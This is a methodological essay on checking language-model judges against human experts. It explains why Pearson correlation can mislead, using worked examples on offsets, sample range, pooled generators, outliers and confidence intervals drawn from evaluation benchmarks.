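Correlations from different studies are hard to compare, even within one field. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies and compared correlations between language-model judges and experts in 13 of them. These correlations ranged from 0.40 to 0.94, with a median of 0.69. They tended to be high on tasks such as clinical-skills scoring, where one GPT-4 judge reached 0.92, and low on open-ended counselling, where a GPT-4o judge reached 0.483.

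Some of this range must come from the judges and the tasks, but the panels matter too. Suppose experts have a reliability of 0.5. If a study compares its judge with one expert, a correlation of 0.69 is almost the highest possible, and the corrected figure is 0.98. If another study gets 0.69 against the average of ten experts, the corrected figure is 0.72, about the same as one expert's. The median of 0.69 doesn't reveal whether a typical healthcare judge is excellent or merely adequate. (Ten of the 13 figures are also Pearson correlations, and three are Spearman.)

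Li and colleagues describe a case where the choice of reference made an even bigger difference. A judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority only 51% of the time. Matching at least one expert gets easier as the panel grows, because more varied opinions give the judge more chances to match one.

### When the experts disagree for a reason

Disagreement between experts can be a real difference of opinion, although the discussion so far has treated it as error. The concert promoter and the proofreader disagreed about the poster with the misspelled sponsor because they cared about different things. If half the panel gives a poster 4 and the other half gives it 2, the reference score is 3, the same as for a poster that everyone considers a 3.

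An average can also hide that a judge agrees with only some of the experts. A large panel might be half promoters and half proofreaders, with close agreement inside each group. If the two groups' scores have the same spread but correlate at only 0.2, a judge that reproduces the proofreaders' scores exactly will correlate at 0.77 with the average of the whole panel. Many papers would report that figure as strong agreement with experts, even though the judge's correlation with the promoters is only 0.2.

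Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond correlation*, argue that a single overall correlation can obscure differences between human and machine labels. They found that when people disagree on a large share of the items, a model can appear to match the majority as well as people match each other, or better. As the share of items with consistent human labels grows, the model falls well behind the human baseline. This is worrying because the consistent items are the ones that most clearly have a right answer. They recommend splitting the items by how much the human raters disagree and reporting results for each group.

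The managers' ratings would be worth splitting this way because the managers disagreed a great deal, with an average correlation of 0.158 between pairs. If the judge also did well on the pieces of advice that the managers rated consistently, the 0.715 correlation would be much more convincing. With only ten pieces of advice, though, each group would be too small to show much.

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, raise a related objection that applies even to a single rater. A rubric may allow several reasonable readings, so one expert could defend either a 2 or a 3 for the same item. Reducing the panel's ratings to one "gold" score then penalizes a judge for giving another score that the experts would have accepted. One remedy is to ask raters for every score they consider reasonable and check whether the judge's score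 is among them. This takes longer, and a rater who accepts nearly every score makes the test very easy to pass.

Averaging can still be reasonable. Someone choosing an image generator usually wants one number, and when experts disagree about whether a bar in a chart has the right height, one of them has probably misread the chart. Averaging is much harder to defend for taste, tone or usefulness, where a different mix of experts would produce a different true score. With three promoters for every proofreader, the disputed poster would get 3.5 instead of 3. For such criteria, researchers should report the judge's correlation with each group of experts as well as with the overall average, which requires recruiting enough people from each group and keeping their individual scores.

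## Does a high correlation mean that the judge gives the same scores?

No. A judge can correlate perfectly with the experts without ever giving an item the same score as they do.

Pearson's r doesn't change if you add a constant to every judge score or multiply every judge score by a positive constant. If each judge score x becomes a + bx, with b greater than zero, its distance from the judge's average is multiplied by b. This multiplies both the numerator and the denominator of r by b, so r stays the same.

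Correlation is therefore a poor measure of agreement, which is how close the scores themselves are. Several other measures do change when one set of scores is shifted or stretched.

### Three judges and five charts

Suppose three judges score the five edited charts from the previous section. The lenient judge scores each chart 20 points higher than the experts did. The compressed judge gives each chart a score halfway between the experts' score and 50. The noisy judge's errors follow no consistent pattern, but it scores four of the charts 10 points above or below the experts' scores.

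| Chart | Experts | Lenient judge | Compressed judge | Noisy judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 40 | 35 | 30 |
| B | 40 | 60 | 45 | 30 |
| C | 50 | 70 | 50 | 50 |
| D | 60 | 80 | 55 | 70 |
| E | 80 | 100 | 65 | 70 |

The simplest measure is the mean difference, the judge's average score minus the experts'. It is 20 points for the lenient judge but zero for the other two, because their positive and negative errors cancel. The mean absolute error avoids this by averaging the sizes of the errors and ignoring their direction.

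Limits of agreement describe how far apart the two scores for a single item are likely to be. They run from 1.96 standard deviations below the mean difference to 1.96 above it, and should contain about 95% of the differences if those are normally distributed.

Quadratic-weighted kappa compares the judge's squared errors with what chance would produce:

kappa = 1 − (average squared gap on the same item) / (average squared gap if the scores were paired at random)

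The lenient judge's squared gap is 400 on every chart. Pairing each of its scores with each of the experts' scores gives an average squared gap of 1,200, so kappa is 1 − 400/1,200, or 0.67. Because the gaps are squared, one gap of 20 points counts as much as four gaps of 10. Researchers normally use kappa for scales with a few fixed levels, such as 1 to 5, but the arithmetic is the same here.

The intraclass correlation, the measure of consistency in the ChartSync study, comes in two main forms. The consistency form ignores a constant difference between raters, while the absolute-agreement form counts it as error:

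absolute agreement = item variance / (item variance + variance between raters' averages + leftover variance)

For the lenient judge and the experts, this is 500/(500 + 200 + 0), or 0.71. The consistency form would be 1, so it is important for a paper that reports an intraclass correlation to say which form it used.

| Measure | Lenient judge | Compressed judge | Noisy judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson's r | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
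| Mean difference | +20 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean absolute error | 20 | 8 | 8 |
| Limits of agreement | +20 to +20 | −22 to +22 | −20 to +20 |
| Quadratic-weighted kappa | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Intraclass correlation (absolute agreement) | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.91 |

The noisy judge has the lowest correlation but the highest kappa and intraclass correlation. That doesn't make it the best judge to use, because the lenient and compressed judges' errors can be corrected exactly once they are known. Subtracting 20 from the lenient judge's scores gives the experts' scores, and so does doubling the compressed judge's distances from 50. No such rule can correct the noisy judge's scores, because it gives charts A and B the same score although the experts scored them 20 points apart.

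Casabianca and colleagues make the same point about essay-scoring programs. A testing company can set the average and spread of a program's scores after building it, but it can't raise the correlation that way. This is a good reason to look at the correlation first. But these corrections are possible only if someone has measured the offset, and a paper that reports only r doesn't give readers the information they need to make them.

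### GUI-GenBench: one set of screens, three scores

GUI-GenBench, the benchmark of generated app screens, has some of the highest correlations in this literature. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) first released it as *GEBench*. It has 700 tasks in Chinese and English. In some, the generator gets a screenshot and an instruction, such as to tap a button, and has to draw the next screen. In the multi-step tasks, it gets a starting screen and a goal, such as ordering a coffee, and has to draw the five screens that lead there.

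A judge scores each result from 0 to 5 on five criteria: whether it achieves the goal, whether the steps make sense, whether unrelated parts of the screen stay the same, whether the interface looks plausible, and visual quality. The benchmark converts the scores to a 100-point scale and averages them.

To check the scoring, four experts independently scored 100 samples from each of five generators. The samples were evenly spread, with ten for each combination of language and task type. Li and colleagues averaged the four experts' scores, with no arbitration step, and correlated the averages with a judge's scores separately for each generator:

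| Generator | Correlation with experts (r) |
|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 0.993 |
| GPT-Image-1 | 0.983 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit | 0.965 |
| Bagel | 0.961 |
| LongCat-Image | 0.958 |

It isn't clear whether each correlation is based on 100 single samples or on averages over groups of samples, such as the ten combinations of language and task. The formula in the paper fits either reading. Averages seem more likely for the highest correlations. Unless the judge shares the experts' errors, a correlation of 0.993 over single samples would need a panel reliability of at least 0.985, and about 0.94 for each expert alone, even with a perfect judge. Few panels are that consistent. Li and colleagues don't report how well their experts agreed, although they note that this could be calculated from the individual scores.

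They also don't say which of the benchmark's three judges they correlated with the experts. This matters because the judges' scores can differ. For Nano Banana Pro's multi-step results, Gemini 3 Pro gave an average of 69, GPT-4o gave 88 and Qwen3-VL gave 92.

The gap between the judges' scores varies by criterion. Gemini and GPT-4o were within 4 points of each other on whether Nano Banana Pro reached the goal and on visual quality, but GPT-4o scored it 28 points higher on whether the steps made sense, 26 higher on consistency and 35 higher on plausibility. Each level of the rubric is worth 20 points, so the two judges were more than a level apart on all three, even though both were given the same descriptions of the levels.

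These gaps hardly affect the correlation between the judges. Across the benchmark's 12 generators, GPT-4o's multi-step scores average 26 points higher than Gemini's, yet the two sets correlate at 0.97. Gemini's and Qwen's scores correlate at 0.98, with an average gap of 22 points. If the experts' average scores correlated strongly with Gemini's, they would also correlate strongly with the other two judges'. So the human study, with its correlations of 0.96 to 0.99, gives almost no help in choosing between scores of 69, 88 and 92.

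Li and colleagues write that the correlations don't establish absolute calibration, which would require a given score to mean the same thing whether it came from the judge or the experts. They describe the human study as one check, not a complete validation. They publish the three judges' results separately and treat none of them as the truth.

### A judge that scored 15 points too low

*How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (Oamen, Osei and colleagues, 2026) did report the offset. Its benchmark asks models to describe bar charts, line plots and pie charts from scientific papers. The judge, GPT-4o, receives the model's description, the figure, an expert's description of the figure and a checklist of 11 to 15 things to cover. A program turns the errors the judge finds into penalties and subtracts them from 100.

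Three annotators with graduate-level training in language processing scored 120 descriptions, made by four generators from 30 figures. Two annotators independently scored 39 of these. Their scores were very consistent, with a correlation of 0.92 and an absolute-agreement intraclass correlation of 0.91. The scores differed by 7.6 points on average.

The judge did much worse. Its correlation with the human scores was 0.68, and its scores were 15.0 points lower on average. The mean absolute error can't be smaller than the mean difference, so the judge was typically at least 15 points away from a person, about twice the distance between two people. Mistral Large 3, a second judge that scored the same 120 descriptions, did better on both counts, with a correlation of 0.80 and an offset of 9.8 points. (GPT-4o reported omissions far more often than the annotators did, which probably explains part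 of its strictness.)

The constant part of the offset doesn't affect r, so it can't explain why the correlation was only 0.68. But the offset varied by generator. GPT-4o scored Gemma 3 27B's descriptions 9.4 points too low and GPT-5.2's 25.6 points too low. If people rated GPT-5.2's descriptions 16 points higher than Gemma's, the judge would rate the two about equal. Differences like these lower the correlation, and no single correction can remove them.

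Oamen and colleagues conclude that the offsets don't alter the ranking of the generators, but they report a Spearman correlation of 0.80 between the human and automated rankings of the four. With four generators and no ties, 0.80 means that the rankings weren't identical, because the judge swapped two generators that were next to each other in the human ranking. That is a small error, and with 30 figures it could be chance.

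These offsets also shouldn't be added to the benchmark's main results as a correction, because they don't carry over from the 30 figures that people scored to the full set of 250. GPT-5.2 averages 91.6 on the full set, and adding its offset of 25.6 would give it 117 out of 100. On the 30 figures, the judge must have given it an average of 74.4 or less, since people could give at most 100. Something made that sample very different from the full benchmark.

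### The thresholds used in essay scoring

Testing companies have had to decide how much disagreement to accept from a scoring program. According to Casabianca and colleagues, many of them follow three rules of thumb from a 2012 paper by Williamson and colleagues:

| Check | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Correlation or quadratic-weighted kappa between program and human | At least 0.70 |
| Loss of kappa compared with two humans | Less than 0.10 |
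| Standardised mean difference | Less than 0.15 |

The reasoning behind the 0.70 threshold is that a program with a correlation of 0.70 accounts for roughly half of the variation in the human scores, since 0.70 squared is 0.49. This argument is not very strong, because it is unclear why half should be enough and the reasoning applies to correlations, not to kappa. The lenient judge accounts for all the variation in the experts' scores and still fails with a kappa of 0.67.

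The threshold also isn't adjusted for how reliable the human scores are, so the same judge could fail against one expert's scores and pass against the average of ten experts' scores.

The second rule partly deals with this by using human agreement as the standard. Suppose two people reach a kappa of 0.90 on simple questions, while the program reaches 0.72 with one of them. The program passes the first rule but fails the second, because its kappa is 0.18 lower than the kappa between the two people.

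The standardised mean difference in the third rule is the mean difference divided by the standard deviation of the human scores (or of both sets pooled). If the human scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, a threshold of 0.15 allows an offset of up to 3 points. Casabianca and colleagues give no specific reason for 0.10 or 0.15, and both look like conventions kept because they worked reasonably well.

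Neither judge in the scientific-figures study would meet all three rules. GPT-4o's correlation of 0.68 is just below the required 0.70, while Mistral's 0.80 passes. If we use correlations in place of kappa, GPT-4o's agreement is 0.24 lower than the two annotators' agreement with each other and Mistral's is 0.12 lower, so both fail the second rule. Both must also fail the third, because an offset of 9.8 points would pass only if the human scores had a standard deviation of over 65, and on a scale from 0 to 100 it can't be much more than 50.

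A benchmark should apply the third rule to each generator separately. A judge that scores one generator 10 points too high and another 10 points too low has an overall mean difference of zero, so it would pass even though its comparison of the two is off by 20 points.

### One number for correlation, offset and spread

The proportional reduction in mean-squared error (PRMSE) combines these problems in a single figure. It compares the judge's squared errors in predicting the true scores with those of a baseline that gives every item the average true score. A PRMSE of 1 means that the judge predicts the true scores perfectly, 0 means that it does no better than the baseline, and a negative value means that it does worse.

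Casabianca and colleagues split it into three parts:

PRMSE = ρ² − (M − T)²/V − (S − ρ × D)²/V

Here ρ is the judge's correlation with the true scores, which researchers estimate by correcting for rater error. M and T are the averages of the judge's scores and the true scores, S and D are their standard deviations, and V is the variance of the true scores, or D². The first part, the squared correlation, is the best result the judge could achieve. The second part is the penalty for an offset, and the third is the penalty for the wrong spread.

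Suppose that the true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, and that a judge with the same spread correlates with them at 0.95. If its scores are also 20 points too high, then

PRMSE = 0.95² − 20²/400 − (20 − 19)²/400 = 0.9025 − 1 − 0.0025 = −0.10

Despite a correlation that most benchmark authors would be delighted with, this judge's scores are further from the true scores than if it had ignored the charts and given every one the average. The same judge does very well without the offset:

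| Scores used | PRMSE | Typical error (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, no offset | 0.90 | 6.3 points |
| Judge, 10 points too high | 0.65 | 11.8 points |
| Judge, 20 points too high | −0.10 | 21.0 points |
| The average true score for every item | 0 | 20.0 points |

The comparison is a bit unfair to the judge because the lazy method requires knowing the average true score. The judge gets that average wrong, but someone who knew it could correct the judge's scores too. A reader who uses the judge's scores without correcting them gets errors of 21 points.

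The third part of the formula implies that the best spread for the judge's scores is ρ × D, which is smaller than the spread of the true scores unless the correlation is perfect. A judge with a correlation of only 0.5 and no offset has a PRMSE of 0.25 if its scores are half as spread out as the true scores, but a PRMSE of 0 if it matches their spread. When a judge's scores are uncertain, keeping them close to the average reduces the squared error, so some compression is sensible. Casabianca and colleagues note that kappa, by contrast, is highest when the judge matches the average and spread of the human ratings.

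They tested such changes on the picture-description question from the English test mentioned earlier. Shifting the scoring program's scores by 0.57 standard deviations left their correlation with the true scores at 0.993, but kappa fell from 0.90 to 0.78 and PRMSE fell from 0.986 to 0.661. Adding enough random noise to reduce PRMSE by a similar amount lowered the correlation to somewhere between 0.78 and 0.84.

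PRMSE has its own drawbacks. Estimating it requires at least two human ratings for some of the items, and researchers have not agreed on a threshold for it. It can also contradict the older measures. Casabianca and colleagues found one test question on which a program had a kappa of 0.86 and a standardised mean difference of 0.01, both well within the usual limits, but a PRMSE of only 0.25.

### When an offset matters

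An offset is harmless if the scores are used only to rank generators, the same judge scores all of them, and the offset is the same for each. The VISTA-Bench judge, for example, scored every generator too high but still ranked them correctly. A benchmark author who only needs a ranking can reasonably care more about correlation than about agreement.

The scores themselves matter when there is a pass mark. If a chart needs 60 points to be good enough to publish, the experts pass charts D and E. The lenient and compressed judges both correlate perfectly with the experts, but the lenient judge passes four of the five charts and the compressed judge passes only chart E. The noisy judge passes the same two charts as the experts.

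The same thing happened in the English test, where scores place students in one of four proficiency levels. Casabianca and colleagues recalculated the levels on a shortened version with 16 questions, using the shifted scores for the picture question and human scores for the other written answers. The share of students in the lowest level fell from 36.7% to 29.5%, and agreement with the levels based entirely on human scores fell from 98.8% to 92.2%. On the full test of 32 questions, agreement fell only from 99.3% to 99.1%, because each question counted for less.

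Offsets matter just as much when scores come from different judges. In GUI-GenBench, Gemini gives Nano Banana Pro a multi-step score of 69.1, and GPT-4o gives Seedream 4.0, a weaker generator, 70.3. A leaderboard that mixed these scores would rank Seedream higher, although each of the three judges scored Nano Banana Pro at least 15 points above it. A benchmark that changes judges should therefore rescore old outputs before adding new generators. Rescoring everything can still change the order at the top. On these tasks, Nano Banana Pro leads by 11 points when Gemini is the judge, but is third, 2 points behind the leader, when GPT-4o is.

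If researchers need the judge's scores to be on the same scale as the experts', they can fit a line that converts the judge's scores to the experts' scale, using items that both have scored. They should then check the conversion on new items, and on each generator separately. In the scientific-figures study, adding 15 points to every score GPT-4o gave would bring the overall mean difference from the experts to zero, but GPT-5.2's descriptions would still score about 11 points too low, and Gemma's nearly 6 points too high.

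## How does the choice of items change the correlation?

The same judge can correlate with the experts at 0.9 on one set of items and at 0.5 on another, even if its scores are equally accurate on both. Pearson's r depends on how large the errors are compared with the differences between items, so r is higher when the items differ more. A few extreme items can therefore raise it, and so can mixing outputs from good and bad generators.

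### Wide and narrow ranges

Suppose a judge scores posters from 1 to 5, and its errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The reference scores have errors of their own, with a standard deviation of 0.3. If all these errors are unrelated, then

r = V / √((V + 0.25) × (V + 0.09))

where V is the variance of the true scores. In this table, only the spread of the posters' quality changes:

| Standard deviation of true scores | r |
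|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.90 |
| 0.8 | 0.79 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.21 |

A benchmark author who samples posters ranging from very poor to excellent will be near the top of the table, while a designer choosing between several drafts from one good generator will be near the bottom. This makes 0.90 the wrong figure for the designer to rely on.

A ceiling also narrows the range of scores. If nearly every poster gets a 5, the experts can't score the best ones higher, and most of the remaining variation is rater error. The managers who gave nearly all the business advice a 4 or a 5 had this problem. A low r on such items doesn't show that the judge is inaccurate, because a perfect judge would get one too.

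Real judges' correlations vary a lot between sets of items. In *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score*, LLaVA-Critic-7B had a correlation of 0.164 with human scores on one data set and 0.402 on another. The share of its scores within one point of the human ones differed much less, at 79% on the first and 88% on the second. But the two data sets involve different tasks, so the range of quality may explain only part of the difference in correlation.

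### Four questions from a Japanese exam

In *Human-Grounded Multimodal Benchmark with 900K-Scale Aggregated Student Response Distributions*, Takami, Tateisi and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models questions from Japan's national exam for 14- and 15-year-olds. Two of the authors and a GPT-4o judge marked the written answers. The researchers then correlated the models' human-marked and judge-marked accuracy in each subject. The correlation was 0.899 for science and 0.600 for mathematics, which had ten written questions each, and zero for Japanese, which had only four.

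Takami and colleagues attribute the zero correlation to the narrow range of scores, the tiny sample and the judge's tendency to give some models no marks. The individual results support this. In Japanese, eight of the 11 models had a human-marked accuracy of exactly 25%, or one answer in four. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each had 37.5% because the two raters disagreed on one answer, and Gemma 3 12B had 0%. The judge gave every model either 0% or 25%.

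With so little variation, one model can change the correlation a lot. Leaving out Gemma moves it from 0 to -0.50, and also leaving out Qwen2.5-VL, the other open-weight model, moves it to -0.598. These data are hardly enough to tell how GPT-4o marks Japanese answers, including whether it gives higher marks to worse ones.

In this study, though, range doesn't explain why the correlation was lower in mathematics than in science, because human-marked accuracy ran from 30% to 90% in both. One possible cause is how the judge scored particular models. Its mark was 25 points below the human mark for GPT-5 and 25 points above it for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

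### A few extreme items

Suppose that 49 posters all score around 4.5, with a standard deviation of 0.3 for both the judge and the experts, and that the two sets of scores are uncorrelated. The fiftieth poster is a blank page, and the judge and the experts all give it a 1. Including it raises the correlation from 0 to 0.73, but provides no evidence that the judge can distinguish between real posters.

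Machine-translation researchers have had this problem with their automatic metrics. *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) re-examined the results of a 2019 competition that correlated metrics with human ratings of whole translation systems. Two of the 22 English-to-German systems had human ratings far from those of the rest.

| Metric | All 22 systems | Without the two outliers |
|---|---|---|
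| YiSi-1 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| BLEU | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| YiSi-2 | 0.92 | -0.01 |

The two outliers produced the whole correlation of YiSi-2, which compares a translation with the original text rather than with a human translation, and made it appear to be an excellent metric. BLEU looked nearly as good as YiSi-1 only when the outliers were included.

Outliers can also lower a correlation. In Gujarati-to-English translation, most metrics scored one bad system too high, and removing it raised BLEU's correlation from 0.83 to 0.97. That error is important when judging the metrics, so Mathur and colleagues advise against reporting only the correlation computed without outliers.

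To find outliers, they used the median of the human scores and the typical distance from it:

MAD = 1.483 × median of |score − median score|

Mathur and colleagues removed any system more than 2.5 MADs from the median. Suppose seven generators have average human scores of 30, 70, 72, 73, 75, 76 and 78. The median is 73 and the MAD is 4.4, so the generator with 30 is nearly 10 MADs away. The more familiar method, which counts standard deviations from the mean, would keep that generator, because its low score inflates the standard deviation to 17 and is therefore only 2.2 standard deviations below the mean. They looked for outliers in the human scores alone, because an item on which the metric and the humans differ widely may be the error that a study needs to find.

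Translation researchers have since moved towards comparing systems in pairs. In the simplest version, a metric's score is the share of pairs it ranks in the same order as people do. The 22 systems form 231 pairs, and the two outliers appear in 41 of them. A metric that placed both outliers correctly and guessed the rest would get about 59% of the pairs right, which looks much weaker than a correlation of 0.92. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the competition's official measures in 2024 and 2025 included soft pairwise accuracy, which also accounts for how statistically certain each comparison is.

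### Pooling generators

Mixing generators can create a correlation even without extreme items. Suppose the judge and the experts score 100 images from each of two generators, and both give the first generator an average of 1.5 and the second an average of 4.5. Within each generator, both sets of scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 and are uncorrelated with each other.

Each generator's average is 1.5 points from the overall average of 3, which adds 1.5², or 2.25, to the variance of both sets of scores. The spread within the generators adds 0.5², or 0.25. The two sets of scores move together only between generators, so

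r = 2.25 / (2.25 + 0.25) = 0.90

The scatter plot would show two round clouds, one at the bottom left and one at the top right. Although the study has 200 images, the 0.90 comes entirely from the judge scoring the better generator higher on average. If the two generators' average scores were 3 and 4 instead, r would be 0.50.

A judge can raise the pooled correlation further by exaggerating the gap between generators. Suppose the experts' averages are 2.5 and 3.5, and everything else stays the same. A judge with the same averages gets an r of 0.50. A judge with averages of 1.5 and 4.5 gets 0.67, although its scores are further from the experts'. Its r is higher because it stretches only the gap between generators; stretching every score equally would leave r unchanged. Similarly, the language-model judge in *EuroExec* (2026), a benchmark of executive decisions, overrated the best models and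 underrated the worst. *EuroExec* calls the resulting increase in correlation an artifact.

Pooling can also make a good judge look bad. If the experts rate two generators equally, but the judge scores one a point too high and the other a point too low, a correlation of 0.8 within each generator falls to 0.36 overall.

The simplest remedy is to calculate r for each generator separately, as GUI-GenBench did. *GENIUS* (An, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of image generation under unfamiliar rules, did the same with 100 images and five experts. Its judge's correlation with the experts was 0.963 for Nano Banana Pro and 0.966 for Bagel, so the gap between the two generators can't have produced either figure. Pooling the criteria could still have produced them. Across the benchmark's tasks, Bagel scored 49 to 84 out of 100 for aesthetic quality but only 22 to 33 for following the rules,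 and that gap would raise a correlation that combined the criteria. The judge's average error on individual criteria was at most 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 2, which is better evidence that its scores were close to the experts'.

Quality usually varies less within one generator than across several, so a within-generator r will often be lower even for a good judge. Differences in difficulty between prompts can still raise r, as they probably did for the translation metric that never saw the translation. *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation* (2024) cites research showing that both pooled and within-system correlations can be unfair for reasons like these. A study with enough data should therefore also compare different generators' outputs for the same prompt.

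### Averages over 25 models

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) reports correlations for single items and for whole generators from the same ratings. Contreras mainly studied whether language models' answers to personality questionnaires predict their behaviour. To measure the behaviour, Contreras collected 2,500 responses from 25 models. Three language-model judges scored the responses on five traits, and 151 people rated 300 of them.

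Over those 300 responses, the correlation between judges and people ranged from 0.14 for deference to 0.60 for guardedness (how cautious a response was). When Contreras averaged the scores for each model, the correlations rose to between 0.38 and 0.78, because averaging cancelled much of the error. The median model had 37 human ratings.

Contreras chose the 300 responses partly by the judges' scores, so that low, middle and high scores were all well represented, and warns that this widened the range of scores. When the judges' averages covered all 2,500 responses, the correlation for guardedness fell from 0.78 to 0.63. The wider range may not account for all of that drop, because the second comparison included judge scores for 2,200 responses that nobody had rated. For three of the other four traits, the correlation changed by 0.03 or less.

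### When to balance the sample

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) balanced their sample more strictly in *DataMagic*. Their system makes data videos, which combine animated charts with narration, and a Gemini 2.5 Pro judge scores the videos from 1 to 5. To check the judge, they chose 15 videos from each of four score bands (1–2, 2–3, 3–4 and 4–5), balanced across the systems that made them. Three experts scored the 60 videos. The judge's correlation with the experts' average was 0.91, and its average error was 0.38 points.

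Balancing the sample helps show how a judge behaves over the whole scale. If only 5% of videos score above 4, a random sample of 60 will contain about three of them, too few to tell whether the judge's scores are too high at the top of the scale. But the 0.91 correlation comes from a sample with as many terrible and excellent videos as mediocre ones, so it shouldn't be compared directly with the 0.78 from *VIF-Bench*, whose 168 images were a uniform random sample.

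Pooling videos from low-scoring and high-scoring systems probably also raises the sample's correlation. In the main experiment, videos from ordinary language models averaged between 1.91 and 2.22, while those from versions of DataMagic averaged between 3.38 and 3.89. Some of the 0.91 correlation may therefore come from the judge telling these two groups apart.

Researchers can recover the natural mix by weighting. Choosing videos by the judge's score doesn't change what experts typically think of a video that the judge gave a 2. It only changes how many such videos are in the sample. Each video's weight is its band's share of the whole benchmark divided by the band's share of the sample. With invented benchmark shares:

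| Judge's score | Share of benchmark | Share of sample | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 10% | 25% | 0.4 |
| 2–3 | 60% | 25% | 2.4 |
| 3–4 | 25% | 25% | 1.0 |
| 4–5 | 5% | 25% | 0.2 |

The researchers then use the weights in every average and sum in Pearson's formula. A correlation of 0.91 in the balanced sample becomes about 0.82 in this benchmark if the judge's scores are spread evenly within each band and the experts' scores follow them in a straight line with equal scatter. Because the weights are so unequal, 60 videos provide only about as much information as 34 equally weighted ones.

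This works best when the bands come from the judge's scores, because the judge has scored the whole benchmark and so the natural shares are known. If the bands come from the experts' scores, the researchers would have to estimate the shares from a separate random sample. The sample also has to include every band, because weighting can't make up for a missing one. Choosing 30 videos from the lowest band and 30 from the highest would raise the correlation from 0.91 to about 0.95, but the sample would include no videos from the middle, where most of them are.

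### How many items are enough?

Even a random sample may happen to contain items that are unusually easy for the judge to score. A 95% confidence interval shows how much this could matter. *ValueGround* (Wang, Leiter and colleagues, 2026) is a good example because it used only 36 items. The benchmark turns opposing answers to survey questions about values into pairs of images, and an automatic judge checks how well each pair fits the answers. The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.633 with the average of four annotators.

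The usual method starts with Fisher's transformation, which is necessary because r can't go above 1 and its errors are therefore lopsided:

z = ½ × ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)) = ½ × ln(1.633 / 0.367) = 0.746

The standard error of z depends only on the number of items:

1 / √(n − 3) = 1 / √33 = 0.174

The interval for z is 0.746 ± 1.96 × 0.174, or 0.405 to 1.088. Reversing the transformation gives an interval for r of roughly 0.38 to 0.80.

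Wang and colleagues compare the judge's correlation of 0.633 with a leave-one-out correlation of 0.581 among the annotators and call the two comparable. That is reasonable, but given the interval around 0.633, the judge could also be clearly worse or clearly better than an annotator. On one of the four criteria, whether the first image matches its answer, the judge's correlation was 0.345, with an interval from 0.02 to 0.60 by the same calculation.

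For an observed correlation of 0.70, the intervals are:

| Items | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.13 to 0.92 |
| 36 | 0.48 to 0.84 |
| 100 | 0.58 to 0.79 |
| 200 | 0.62 to 0.76 |
| 400 | 0.65 to 0.75 |

A study needs about four times as many items to halve the width of the correlation's confidence interval. A couple of hundred items is a sensible minimum for an overall correlation, and separate correlations for each generator need more.

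Generator-level correlations are far less certain because each generator is one data point. With four generators, an r of 0.90 has a confidence interval from -0.45 to nearly 1. In German-to-English translation, Mathur and colleagues found that BLEU's correlation with human ratings was 1 for the systems ranked second to fifth and -1 for those ranked first to fourth, although the two groups shared three of their four systems.

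### When items aren't independent

The interval formula assumes that every item provides separate evidence. Wang and colleagues' four annotators gave 144 ratings of each criterion, but they rated only 36 items. Using 144 in the formula would make the interval too narrow, from 0.52 to 0.72. More ratings of the same 36 image pairs make their reference scores more precise, but they can't show how the judge would do on other pairs.

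Several outputs from one prompt cause a similar problem. If a prompt asks for a poster with a long Welsh place name and the judge can't read Welsh, it may make the same mistake on all ten posters made from that prompt. A rough formula for the equivalent number of independent items is

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *c*)

where *m* is the number of outputs per prompt and *c* is how strongly the evidence from outputs of the same prompt is correlated. With 200 posters from 20 prompts and a *c* of 0.3, the study has the equivalent of about 54 independent posters.

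It is safer to calculate the interval by resampling whole prompts. The researchers draw 20 prompts at random from the original 20, allowing repeats, and keep all the outputs of each prompt they draw. They recalculate r, repeat this thousands of times and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval. To generalise to new generators, they should resample generators as well.

The method of accounting for clustering can change a conclusion. Contreras compared models' descriptions of their own verbosity with people's ratings and found a significant relationship using one standard correction, but when Contreras resampled whole models, the interval included zero. The 906 ratings described only 25 models.

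### What to publish

A paper should explain how its authors sampled the items, including whose scores they used if they balanced the sample, and give the number of items, prompts and generators. If the sample isn't random, the paper should report both the weighted and unweighted correlations. It should also give the standard deviation of the reference scores so that readers can recognise a narrow range.

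A small scatter plot with a different colour for each generator would reveal most of the problems described here. Three of them could have the same r, but the plot would show the blank poster as a lone dot in a corner, the two pooled generators as separate clouds, and a ceiling as a row of dots along one edge.

The paper should report both the pooled correlation and the correlation within each generator, with intervals that account for shared prompts. The correlation of 0.892 for *ChartSync*'s shape score, for example, pools generators of very different quality. If the correlation within single generators were still around 0.85, the judge could probably tell a good edit from a slightly better one. If it were 0.3, the judge might still rank the generators well, but developers would have little reason to trust it to choose between two edits from the same generator.

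## Which errors can a judge miss while its correlation stays high?

A judge can miss errors that are rare, errors that lower an item's score by only a point or so, and errors that the experts miss too. These have little effect on Pearson's r, because it summarises all the items together and doesn't show what went wrong with any of them.

### Five posters with the wrong date

Suppose experts and a judge score 100 concert posters from 1 to 5. On 95 of them, 19 at each score, they agree exactly. The other five look beautiful but give the wrong date. The experts give them a 1. The judge never checks dates and gives them a 5. The products in Pearson's formula add up to 171, and the squared differences add up to 209 for the judge and 209 for the experts, so

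r = 171 / √(209 × 209) = 0.82

This judge has given top marks to five posters with the wrong concert date, even though its correlation of about 0.82 would satisfy most benchmark authors. A judge that checks dates but makes random scoring errors with a standard deviation of one point across all 100 posters would also get about 0.82. Averaging over many posters would mostly cancel the second judge's random errors, but not the first judge's errors about dates.

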